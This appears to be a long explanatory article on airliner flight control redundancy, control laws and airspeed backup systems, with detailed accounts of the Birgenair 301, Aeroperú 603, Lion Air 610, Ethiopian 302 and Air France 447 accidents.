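Airbus uses the same approach for the actuators. The system compares a control surface's commanded position with its measured position. If the two diverge, a standby actuator takes over automatically, and the pilots can call up the details on a cockpit screen. Traverse and colleagues admit that monitors like these can be too "talkative", flagging so many faults that they burden the airline. *From theory to flight tests*, by Goupil, Dayre and Brot, describes Airbus's work to take more advanced fault detection methods from university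 research and validate them for real-time use on board.

Airbus varies the design of its computers at two levels to guard against shared design errors. The command and monitoring channels within each computer share a basic hardware design but run different software. The primary and secondary computers have different processors, specifications, software and coding tools. The secondary software also lacks functions such as envelope protection, and its designers consider it more robust because it is simpler.

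Airbus at first let the two design teams choose their electronic parts separately and relied on them to make different choices. As the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick the same part by accident, so they now coordinate to choose different parts.

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having different secondary computers proved useful. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature disabled both of the main elevator and aileron computers. One batch had a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, an odd failure in a single component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers. In both cases, a shared weakness disabled a whole set of similar computers, but the secondary ones were still available. Two cases in more than 40 million flight hours suggest that such failures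 are rare, but also that extra copies of the same computer would not have been enough.

Both cases involved computers that stopped working. It is harder to protect against a computer that keeps working but sends a bad command, as one apparently did on an A320 in October 2025.

Boeing engineers call a pair of computing lanes fail-passive, because a disagreement makes it shut down harmlessly, and a trio fail-operational, because the majority can carry on. Boeing has since explored pairs as well. Yeh (2007), in *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions*, proposed a cheaper system with three flight computers of two lanes each, or six lanes instead of nine. The actuator control electronics (ACEs) would do the voting. Each ACE would control only a quarter of the main surfaces, so a faulty vote could do less damage than on the 777, where one computer can command half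 of them.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

Spare computers do not help if the measurements are wrong or missing, so Airbus planned which functions would shut off as the aircraft lost data. The computers interpret the pilot's inputs using sets of rules called flight control laws. The entry *Flight Control Laws* in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, lists the stages as normal, alternate and direct law, followed by mechanical backup.

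In normal law, pulling or pushing the sidestick sets the load factor, which is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight and which passengers feel as g-force. When the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft holds its flight path and trims itself. The hard limits are also active, so if the pilot holds the stick fully back, the aircraft slows until its angle of attack is just short of the stall and stays there. In alternate law, the stick feels much the same in pitch, but holding it back can stall the aircraft.

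The details vary between models and failures, but the main losses on the A320 are as follows.

| Law | What the stick does in pitch | What the pilot has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets the load factor | Nothing |
| Alternate | Sets the load factor | Hard limits on stall angle, pitch attitude and bank. A stall warning replaces the stall limit. |
| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick | The load factor limit and automatic trim as well |
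| Mechanical backup | Nothing | The sidestick. The pilot uses the tailplane trim wheel and rudder pedals. |

Airbus removes the limits because a false angle of attack (AoA) reading can trigger them, as happened on Qantas Flight 72, an A330, in 2008. Once the system can no longer check its data, a warning the pilot can ignore is safer than a limit the pilot cannot override.

Traverse and colleagues tie the stages to the number of working ADIRUs, the units that supply air and motion data. With all three, the pilot has full authority inside a protected envelope. With only one, the computers can partly check that unit against other instruments, such as an accelerometer, but warnings replace the protections. With none, the aircraft goes to direct law. An aircraft that loses only its airspeed normally stops at alternate law, because the inertial half of each ADIRU still measures the load factor.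 The system clearly shows the crew which law is active.

The 777 has a similar sequence under different names. In normal mode, all functions work. If the aircraft loses all air data, it drops to secondary mode, in which the flight computers still calculate commands but without envelope protection. In direct mode, the ACEs bypass the flight computers and move the surfaces directly in response to the pilot's controls. The crew can also select direct mode with a switch on the overhead panel, for instance if they suspect a fault in the flight computers. Bartley says the aircraft handles almost the same in direct mode as in secondary.

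These sequences keep the aircraft controllable, but they withdraw the protections during a failure, when the crew is already busy. Goupil, Boada-Bauxell and colleagues describe the aims of RECONFIGURE, a European research project that looked for ways to delay the loss of these protections. One approach was to estimate missing flight measurements from other data so that the normal functions could continue for longer. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, says the project had achieved its main aims when it ended in 2016. That is the project's own assessment, and the airspeed systems on recent airliners are better evidence that the idea is practical.

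### Replacing a lost airspeed

Airbus's first solution to unreliable airspeed was a backup speed scale, available on aircraft including the A320 and A330. If the crew conclude that all three air data sources are unreliable, they switch them off. A coloured scale then replaces the airspeed on their main displays, and GPS altitude replaces the usual altitude. The scale is based on the angle of attack, so it doesn't need the pitot probes. The pilot keeps the pointer in the green band by raising or lowering the nose and adjusting the thrust. A pointer in the red means the aircraft is dangerously slow or fast.

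This gives the crew something reliable to fly by, but only after they have diagnosed the problem and given up the remaining air data. Airbus also restricts the scale to altitudes below 25,000 feet. An airliner that meets ice in the cruise is usually well above that, so its crew must first fly by memorised or tabulated pitch and thrust settings.

The A350's software compares the air data sources, rejects those it finds faulty and automatically switches the displays to a healthy one. If none is left, it displays a backup speed that does not depend on the usual probes. The crew get a usable reading without having to work out which source has failed or turn anything off.

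The Boeing 787 has a comparable system. When its normal airspeed becomes invalid, the displays switch to GPS altitude and a speed calculated with the lift equation from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and inertial measurements. The crew sees an ordinary speed scale, labelled with the new source, instead of a coloured band.

A speed calculated from the aircraft's weight and angle of attack can also reveal an error when two iced probes agree and would outvote a healthy one. If the calculated speed is much higher than the speed the two probes show, the software can detect that they are wrong.

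The calculated speed is only as accurate as the vane readings and the weight entered before departure, so it works best as a temporary replacement, accurate enough to keep the aircraft well clear of a stall.

Traverse (2026), in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, summarised the goal of Airbus's research on future cockpits as giving pilots time and data "in all conditions" so that they can assess the situation and make a good decision. On that view, resolving a fault automatically supports the pilot's judgement instead of replacing it. The A320's backup scale supplies the data, but the crew have to spend time getting it, whereas automatic switching gives them both the data and the time.

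### One blocked probe in four cockpits

The practical differences are easiest to see with a single fault. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 250 knots with its flaps up when ice partly blocks the captain's pitot probe. That probe's reading falls to 200 knots, while all other readings remain correct.

| Aircraft | Airspeed on the two main displays | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| 737-800 | 200 on the left, 250 on the right, with IAS DISAGREE after five seconds | Disconnect the automatic systems, set a safe pitch and thrust from memory, then find the faulty side |
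| A320 | 200 on the left, 250 on the right | Find the faulty side and switch the captain's display to the third source |
| A350 | 250 on both after an automatic switch | Note any message and continue |
| 777 | 250 on both | Continue |

If the left airspeed reading on a 737 is 50 knots too low, the left autopilot, holding a climb speed of 250 knots, will lower the nose to regain speed the aircraft never lost, unless the crew disconnect it first. With the flaps up, the memorised settings are 4° nose up and 75% thrust. Once the crew have checked the standby airspeed and found that the left display is wrong, they can fly by the right-hand one.

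The A320 resolves the fault for its flight controls but leaves the pilots to resolve it on their displays. Its computers compare all three airspeed sources, reject the one that disagrees with the other two and stay in normal law. Each pilot's display, however, has its own source, so the captain still sees 200 knots until someone moves a selector switch. In this respect, an older Airbus is less integrated than a 777, even though it has stricter flight limits.

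On the 777, the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) compares the probes' readings and sends one selected airspeed to both displays, the autopilot and the flight computers, so the pilots don't have to work out which reading is wrong and the automatic systems don't act on a false one. This helps most near the ground, where a 737 crew would have to find the fault while climbing, talking to air traffic control and retracting the flaps.

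If the ice blocks more probes and no two readings agree, the A320 disconnects its autopilot and drops to alternate law, as the similar A330 did on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The 777 drops to secondary mode once it has no valid air data. Both crews must then fly by pitch and thrust, much as the 737 crew would, but in an aircraft that has just lost its protections. The 737's conventional controls have no such protections, so they respond much as they did before. The A350 and 787 displays switch to a backup or calculated speed, which the crew can fly by as long as the measurements behind it are sound.

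## What happened when crews were left to sort out the warnings?

Four airliners crashed between 1996 and 2019 while their pilots were trying to work out which readings and alarms to believe, killing 605 people. Two were Boeing 757s. On one, comparing the airspeed sources would have exposed the fault, but on the other every source was wrong. The other two were Boeing 737 MAXs, on which a false angle-of-attack (AoA) reading set off alarms and caused the aircraft to push its own nose down.

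### Birgenair 301: one wrong airspeed

Birgenair Flight 301 left Puerto Plata, in the Dominican Republic, for Germany on 6 February 1996. The 757 had stood at the airport for about 20 days. The Dominican JIAA's *Final Aviation Accident Report* concluded that an insect had probably left mud or debris in the captain's pitot probe, which had been left uncovered, although nobody recovered the probe to check.

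During the take-off run, the captain noticed that his airspeed indicator was not working, though the first officer's was. The runway was more than 10,000 feet long, and the aircraft could have stopped from 80 knots in 2,280 feet. The captain continued the take-off and asked the first officer to read out the speeds. Half a minute later, the captain's indicator began to work, and he announced it.

In fact the probe was still blocked, and it held air at ground-level pressure, $p_0$. As the aircraft climbed, the static pressure $p_s$ fell, so the indicated speed depended only on height:

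$$V_{\text{shown}}=\sqrt{\frac{2(p_0-p_s)}{\rho_0}}$$

A probe sealed at standard sea-level pressure would give airspeed readings of about 324 knots at 5,344 feet and 357 knots at 6,688 feet, including the correction for compression. The flight recorder logged 327 and 352 knots at those heights, so the captain's airspeed indicator was in effect measuring altitude.

At about 3,500 feet, the captain engaged the centre autopilot. Learmount, who covered the investigation for FlightGlobal, pointed out that this autopilot took its airspeed from the captain's side. The autopilot therefore raised the nose to slow an aircraft that was already losing speed.

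The first two messages the crew received concerned the rudder ratio and Mach trim, two systems that adjust the controls to suit the aircraft's speed, but did not mention airspeed itself. According to the NTSB, the American accident investigators, both were advisories, the lowest of the 757's three alert levels, which appear in white and make no sound. About 20 seconds later, the first officer reported that his airspeed indicator showed only 200 knots and falling. The captain replied that both their indicators were wrong. The two then agreed that the standby indicator was correct, but neither flew by it.

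At 6,688 feet, the overspeed warning sounded. The captain said it didn't matter and ordered the crew to pull its circuit breaker. Thirteen seconds after the noise stopped, the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started. Pilots are supposed to reduce thrust and raise the nose for an overspeed warning, but do the opposite for a stick shaker. The crew cut the thrust, restored it five seconds later and let the nose rise to 21°. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea 85 seconds after the stick shaker began, killing all 189 people on board.

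The pilots had five speed indications: three airspeed indicators and a ground speed on each pilot's screen. When the captain's indicator read about 327 knots, the first officer's read 200 and the ground speed was about 212. Mid-value selection would have rejected the captain's reading, probably before lift-off, when only his indicator was not working. The captain could also have switched his display and the autopilot to the first officer's source, but nobody suggested it.

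JIAA gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to recognise the stick shaker as a stall warning and to recover from the stall. The stick shaker had started just after the crew silenced a loud false alarm. In a simulator, JIAA's investigators found that full thrust and normal stall recovery could save the aircraft. But JIAA also noted that the 757 had no caution or warning for a false airspeed, and that its manual did not link the rudder and trim messages to a false airspeed.

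### Aeroperú 603: every source wrong

Eight months later, on 2 October 1996, Aeroperú Flight 603 took off from Lima at night with 70 people on board. Maintenance workers had taped over the 757's static ports to protect them while polishing the fuselage, and nobody had removed the tape. The captain missed it on his inspection. The tape was about 15 feet above the ground and matched the colour of the surrounding metal, according to the pilot and writer James Albright, who reconstructed the flight from the cockpit recording. In response, the NTSB recommended conspicuous warning flags on static port covers, Lopez reported in FlightGlobal.

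Within seconds of take-off, the copilot said that all the altimeters were stuck. A sealed static port holds ground-level pressure, so the indicated altitude stops rising. The indicated airspeed is also too low in the climb, because the total pressure falls with height while the trapped pressure doesn't. Both errors appear in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*. The altimeters later started moving again, so some air was presumably leaking past the tape. When the aircraft descended, low-pressure air trapped from higher up made it seem higher and faster than it was.

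The crew tried switching to alternate air data, but every source depended on the taped ports. They also asked the controller for their altitude, which seemed to be an outside check. The controller's figure matched their altimeters because the controller's screen showed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder.

The pilots therefore faced a mixture of true and false information for most of the half-hour flight.

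| Alarm or reading | Where it came from | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeed warning, for the last 12 minutes | Air data | No |
| Stick shaker | AoA vanes | Yes |
| "Too low, terrain" | Radio altimeter, which measures height above the surface | Yes |
| Controller's altitude, 9,700 feet just before impact | Aircraft's transponder | No |
| Controller's ground speed, about 220 knots | Radar tracking | Yes |

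The rudder ratio and Mach trim messages also appeared repeatedly, and a windshear alarm had sounded in calm air just after take-off. Albright quotes the Peruvian investigators, who described "multiple alarms and warnings which saturate and bewilder" the pilots.

When the stick shaker and the overspeed warning sounded together, the copilot thought the plane was stalling. The captain called the stall warning fictitious because his altimeter showed a steady 9,500 feet, even with the engines at idle and the speed brakes out, which did not fit a stall. His reasoning was sensible, but the altitude reading was false. The terrain warning later sounded 22 times in 45 seconds. When the copilot asked the controller how that could happen at 10,000 feet, the controller replied that the plane was over the sea.

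The aircraft struck the water at 260 knots, climbed about 200 feet, rolled over and crashed. The official findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives criticise the captain for not following the procedure for terrain warnings and not using the radio altimeters. The crew had enough reliable information to stay out of the sea, but to use it they had to reject three altimeters that agreed with one another and with the controller.

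A vote among the static sources would have given the same wrong result, because they shared a fault. Checking against the radio altimeter, or against an airspeed calculated from the angle of attack, could have exposed it. JIAA's report on Birgenair, with its lessons about false airspeed and the stick shaker, came out three weeks after the Aeroperú crash.

### How MCAS acted on one vane

Unlike the two 757 crews, the 737 MAX crews had to counter the aircraft's trim, because of a program called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it to make the control column feel heavier and reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack with the flaps retracted.

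MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The MAX measures the setting in units, where zero is fully nose-down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators, describes how the original version of MCAS worked:

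1. One of the two flight control computers took charge for the flight. The two computers alternated from one flight to the next.
2. That computer read the AoA from the vane on its own side, without comparing it with the other vane.
3. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle was above a threshold, the computer trimmed the nose down. One such movement lasted about ten seconds.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches.
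5. If the angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, the computer trimmed the nose down again.

If the angle of attack was really high, it would fall as the nose dropped, and MCAS would then return the stabiliser to its original position. If a vane was stuck at a high reading, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down for as long as the flaps stayed up and the trim motor had power.

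The design relied on pilots trimming all the way back after each MCAS movement. If MCAS takes off two units each time and the pilot puts back only one, a stabiliser that starts at five units will reach zero on the fourth cycle. Pulling back on the column normally stops nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling. The pilots could still cut power to the trim motor with either of two cutout switches between them, then turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel.

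### Lion Air 610

The MAX that crashed on 29 October 2018 had a less dangerous angle-of-attack (AoA) fault in the days before. Its left sensor had an intermittent break in a wire. The aircraft's electronics detected the invalid signal and replaced the captain's speed and altitude with warning flags. Several flights landed safely with this fault.

Engineers replaced the sensor the day before the accident. The replacement, overhauled by a repair shop in Florida, read about 21° too high. Its signal was electrically normal, so the aircraft did not flag a sensor failure. KNKT found that the engineer had not recorded the values from the installation test, and that the photographs he supplied as evidence did not show the test on this aircraft. The recorder's data already showed the 21° difference when Lion Air Flight 610 reached 80 knots on the runway.

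KNKT's recorder data give the following sequence, with times in minutes and seconds from lift-off.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0:05 | The left stick shaker starts. Apart from a short break, it continues to the end. |
| 0:04 | The first officer reports IAS DISAGREE. The airspeeds are 164 knots on the left and 173 on the right. |
| 0:32 | He reports ALT DISAGREE. The altitudes are 340 and 570 feet. |
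| 0:57 | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer does not respond. |
| 1:53 | The flaps finish retracting. MCAS trims the nose down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. |
| 2:01 | The captain calls for the flaps again, which stops MCAS, and trims the nose up. The aircraft loses about 600 feet. |
| 2:20 | An "airspeed low" alert sounds at more than 300 knots. |
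| 3:25 | The captain asks for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The first officer takes 72 seconds to find it. |
| 4:47 | The flaps are up again, and MCAS resumes. |
| 10:08 | The captain asks the first officer to take the controls. |
| 10:20 | MCAS trims for eight seconds, from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer trims back for one second. |
| 10:47 | MCAS trims for another eight seconds, to 1.3 units. The first officer is pulling with a force of 82 pounds. |
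| 11:14 | The recording ends. |

At one point, the red-and-black bands marking speeds that were too slow and too fast met on the captain's display, so no speed looked safe. According to the crew's checklist, the stick shaker and speed alerts might be false. It was the right checklist for the readings, but it did not cover the trim.

For more than five minutes, the captain countered MCAS by trimming nose-up after nearly every movement, often for six or seven seconds, while the first officer read the checklist and answered controllers, who kept assigning new headings. After taking over, the first officer used much shorter bursts of trim, and the stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and 34 manual nose-up inputs in the final period with the flaps up, before the crash that killed all 189 people on board.

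### The missing AoA message

The AOA DISAGREE message should have appeared soon after lift-off. It had been standard on new aircraft of the previous 737 generation since 2006, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX. But the MAX software activated the message only if the airline had bought an optional AoA indicator, which about 20% of airlines had done and Lion Air had not.

Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing message did not affect safety and planned to restore it in a 2020 software update. After the accident, a Boeing safety board reached the same conclusion about safety, but the company brought the update forward.

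The message probably would not have saved the flight, because it does not identify the faulty side and its procedure gave the crew nothing to do. Its absence probably mattered more on the ground, where engineers lacked the only message that identified the type of sensor at fault. The repair guide for a speed disagreement listed the AoA sensor fifth of six likely causes, behind the pitot probe, wiring and two pressure modules. KNKT listed the missing message as a contributing factor in the accident, partly because the previous crew could not report it.

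### The same fault the day before

The previous crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same misaligned vane. The left stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed by an average of 15 knots and 1,000 feet. After the flaps came up and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down.

According to KNKT's preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the captain compared both displays with the standby instruments, identified the left side as faulty and handed control to the first officer. When he saw the aircraft trimming itself nose-down, he moved the trim switches to cutout. The recorder shows that the crew later restored power to the trim at about 17,000 feet, and the nose-down trimming returned. They cut the power again, trimmed by hand and continued to Jakarta.

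The fault was therefore survivable with the controls the pilots had. The crew needed to notice that the stabiliser was moving and know which switches would stop it, but they did not need to trace the fault to the AoA vane.

But they had several advantages over the next day's crew. They knew that engineers had just changed the AoA sensor, which KNKT thought "may have helped", according to FlightGlobal. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit gave them another person to watch the instruments. Neither crew had a manual or training that explained MCAS.

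In the maintenance log, the captain then reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the control-feel system, but not the continuous stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the left pressure-sensing system, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft. The Lion Air 610 crew began their flight without knowing about the control problem or its remedy.

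Two flights are too few to show how often crews would have found the answer, but in these two, success depended partly on who was in the cockpit and what they had happened to hear. One crew can also solve a problem without protecting the next crew, if the aircraft does not identify the fault and the log omits the most important symptoms.

### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing issued a bulletin telling pilots that a false AoA reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and that the cutout switches would stop it. When Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its crew therefore had information that both Lion Air crews had lacked.

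Seconds after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right vane read about 15°. The left stick shaker started, falsely warning of a stall. The captain's indicated airspeed fell from 170 to 156 knots and the flight director bar dropped, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Both changes seemed to support the stall warning.

The rest of the sequence comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019). Times run from the failure of the vane.

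| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:38 | After two failed attempts, the captain engages the autopilot. It disconnects about half a minute later, with the flaps retracting. |
| 1:16 | MCAS trims the nose down for nine seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units. |
| 1:28 | The pilots trim back slightly, to 2.4 units. |
| 1:36 | MCAS trims again, to 0.4 units. The pilots bring the stabiliser back to 2.3. |
| 1:51 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches, and the captain agrees. |
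| 1:57 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser doesn't move. |
| 2:36 | The overspeed warning starts and continues to the end. |
| 3:02 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working. |
| 4:27 | Two brief electric trim inputs raise the setting from 2.1 to 2.3 units, so the trim motor must have power again. |
| 4:36 | MCAS trims to 1.0 unit in five seconds, and the aircraft dives. |
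| 5:00 | The recording ends. |

The crew found the remedy 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. By then, the aircraft was badly out of trim, and its engines were still at take-off thrust. As the speed rose, the aerodynamic load on the tail increased, making the trim wheel harder to turn by hand. Restoring electrical power gave the pilots their trim switches back but also reactivated MCAS, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

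Both 757 crews had also faced an overspeed warning and a stick shaker, one after the other on Birgenair 301 and at the same time on Aeroperú 603. In both cases, the stick shaker was right and the overspeed warning was wrong. On Ethiopian 302, it was the other way round. Albright advises treating the stick shaker as probably the more reliable guide when the pitot-static instruments are suspect, because it works independently of them. That advice would have helped on the 757s, but it fails when the fault is in the vane.

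### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to false AoA data. It described the activation as unrecoverable, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The American NTSB and French BEA accepted that MCAS was a cause but disputed other parts of the report.

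The Ethiopian investigators blamed the false vane readings on an electrical fault in the aircraft, but the NTSB (2023) thought an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off. The data favour the NTSB's explanation. The reading jumped by tens of degrees in less than a second, and an anti-ice caution followed almost at once, as it would if the heated vane had broken off. In either case, the design was weak because one bad sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

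The agencies also disagreed about the pilots. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian report left them out. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. BEA criticised the crew for leaving the thrust high and for not carrying out the unreliable-airspeed steps before MCAS activated. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some participants thought the pilots' performance had contributed more than the design did.

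The American and French case is strong on thrust but weaker on trim. Disconnecting the autothrottle and setting a lower thrust was a memorised step, and a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But Boeing's bulletin, which KNKT reprinted, said only that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the control forces before switching it off, not that recovery might depend on doing so. "Unrecoverable" is too strong a word, since the Denpasar crew had recovered, but the Ethiopian crew followed more of the bulletin than a bare finding of pilot error suggests.

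### Alarms without MCAS

On Lion Air 610, the harm done by the alarms can be roughly separated from the harm done by MCAS, because MCAS worked only with the flaps up. For about four and a half minutes, the crew had the stick shaker and conflicting readings but no MCAS commands. They flew untidily and struggled to find a checklist, but the aircraft climbed to about 5,000 feet. After they raised the flaps for the second time, the aircraft crashed within six and a half minutes. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight flew to Jakarta with the stick shaker running and MCAS disabled.

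The alarms alone were therefore survivable on that aircraft, but MCAS turned the faulty reading into a dive. The alarms still drew the first officer into a long checklist for unreliable airspeed when the urgent problem was the stabiliser. They also made MCAS harder to recognise, since the previous generation of 737 could produce the same stick shaker and disagreement alerts without MCAS. Boeing's redesign requires both vanes to agree before MCAS activates. This prevents a single bad vane from causing uncommanded trim, but does not by itself remove the conflicting readings.

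Misleading information was enough to bring down Aeroperú 603, even though the aircraft was controllable and had no uncommanded trim. The crew was flying at night over water, with no visible horizon to check the instruments against, while both MAX accidents happened in daylight. Birgenair 301 falls between these cases because its autopilot raised the nose in response to a false airspeed, but the pilots knew the autopilot was on and could have disconnected it at any time. On the MAX, MCAS could act only with the autopilot off, so a pilot who disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, as the unreliable-airspeed checklist required, met one of the conditions for activating MCAS.

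## What happens when the automation hands the problem back?

Unlike MCAS, which acted on one vane without checking it against the other, the flight computers of an Airbus A330 compare their sensors. On 1 June 2009, on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the computers detected that the airspeeds were unreliable and stopped using them, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The engines and controls were working normally. The aircraft stalled within about a minute and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

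### Ice in the probes

Ice crystals can block any of the A330's three pitot probes, even though each has an electric heater. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the crystals bounce off the outside of the aircraft, so no ice visibly builds up, but some enter the mouth of the probe. If they arrive faster than the heater and drains can clear them, they collect in the tube. The measured total pressure then falls towards static pressure, and the indicated speed falls with it, usually for a minute or two.

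The error spreads to other readings because the computers use the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) to correct them. BEA gives the example of an A330-200, the model that crashed, flying at 35,000 feet when ice reduces its indicated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3.

| | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
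| Outside temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

Software could flag a sudden 249-knot tailwind as implausible, but the A330's flight control computers used simpler tests. Besides voting on the three airspeeds, they had a monitor that reacted if the selected speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. Without that monitor, two iced probes that agreed could have outvoted a healthy one.

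On Flight 447, two probes iced up within about a second of each other and the third followed a few seconds later. The monitor put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the hard limit on the angle of attack. The autopilot, which needs two valid air data sources, disconnected. The computers had avoided using data from two bad probes, but they had no good airspeed to replace it. The aircraft was also too high for the crew to use Airbus's backup speed scale.

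### From 35,000 feet to the sea

The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left seat was 37 and had 4,479 hours. They had just turned slightly left, probably to avoid storm clouds on the radar, and slowed to Mach 0.8.

Times in the table are in minutes and seconds from the disconnection of the autopilot, at 02:10:05 UTC.

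| Time | Altitude (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 35,000 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls 8° to the right in two seconds. The flying pilot takes over and moves the stick left and back. |
| 0:05 | | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again briefly at 0:08. |
| 0:11 | | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". The flying pilot makes large roll inputs and raises the nose, which reaches 11°. |
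| About 0:25 | 37,000 | The other copilot tells him several times to descend. He lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 0:31 | | The left airspeed display recovers and shows 223 knots. |
| 0:46 | 37,500 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls back on the stick. |
| About 1:01 | 38,000 | All three airspeeds agree again, at 185 knots. The nose rises to 16° and the pilot keeps pulling. |
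| 1:37 | 35,000 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the stall warning stops. The AoA is over 40° and the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 1:57 | 31,500 | The flying pilot says "I have no more displays". The thrust levers are at idle. |
| About 2:12 | | He pushes the stick forward. The airspeeds become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| 3:27 | About 10,000 | He announces the altitude. Both pilots then move their sticks at once. |
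| 4:23 | 0 | The recording ends, with the nose 16° up. |

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. If thrust and drag cancel out, a gain in height $\Delta h$ reduces the speed from $v_1$ to $v_2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity:

$$v_2=\sqrt{v_1^2-2g\,\Delta h}$$

An aircraft flying at a true airspeed of 461 knots, typical at this height, would slow to about 380 knots after climbing 3,000 feet. In the thin air at 38,000 feet, its airspeed indicator would show a little over 200 knots. Flight 447's indicated airspeed fell further, to 185 knots, because its thrust was at first too low even for level flight and its drag grew as the angle of attack rose.

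BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection and found that the pilot's inputs had caused most of the pitch movement. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

Shortly before the long stall warning, the other copilot tried to get a better airspeed reading by switching the flying pilot's display to the third air data source. The second source was about to recover and the third was still blocked, so the change prolonged the false reading. Even so, the right-hand display was wrong for at most 61 seconds, the standby for 54 and the left for 29, and the probes were free of ice for most of the descent.

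### Why lowering the nose set off the stall warning

The A330's stall warning relies on the angle-of-attack vanes, but the computers treat the vane readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. A vane needs enough airflow to line up properly, so without this rule its readings might set off false warnings. The rule's weakness is that it uses low measured speed as evidence of weak airflow.

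Flight 447 was falling about as fast as it was moving forward. The air therefore met its forward-facing pitot probes from well below, and they registered too little pressure. The warning then worked in reverse:

1. With the nose held up, the AoA rose above 40° and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.
2. The computers marked the AoA as invalid, so the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still deeply stalled.
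3. When the pilot lowered the nose, the AoA fell a little and the measured speeds rose, which made the AoA valid again.
4. The warning restarted, because the angle was still far above the stall threshold.
5. When he pulled back, the speeds fell and the warning stopped again.

A pilot judging his inputs by the warning would have concluded that pulling back was helping. The warning restarted ten times after the long warning, and BEA found that the pilot responded by raising the nose at least twice. No valid angle-of-attack reading after that point was below 35°. BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned, so the reversed warning did not cause the stall, but it made it harder for the captain to understand the situation.

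The aircraft had other evidence of the stall. In the last recorded moment, it was moving over the ground at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute (108 knots), so its path was about 45° below the horizon while its nose was 16° above it. Ignoring wind, that gives an AoA of about 61°, and the calculation doesn't need a pitot probe or a vane.

Icing had also cut short the first warnings. The warning threshold falls as the Mach number rises, and at Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5° above the normal cruising angle. When all three Mach readings dropped sharply, the computers applied the threshold for slow flight, about 10°, and the warning stopped after a second. The other copilot responded, "What is that?" BEA calculated that the warning should have lasted about five seconds.

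### How other crews survived

The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in the cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on Flight 447.

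None of the recordings or crew accounts showed a crew applying the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews didn't recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of them thought the AoA sensors disagreed. In two cases the autopilot was back on while the two airspeeds it relied on were wrong but matched each other.

The aircraft stayed under control because the pilots concentrated on the flight path. They kept the nose near its cruising attitude or descended to gain a wider margin from the stall. Five descended deliberately after a stall warning, one by 3,500 feet. Apart from these descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. When the ice cleared, the crews could use their autopilots again.

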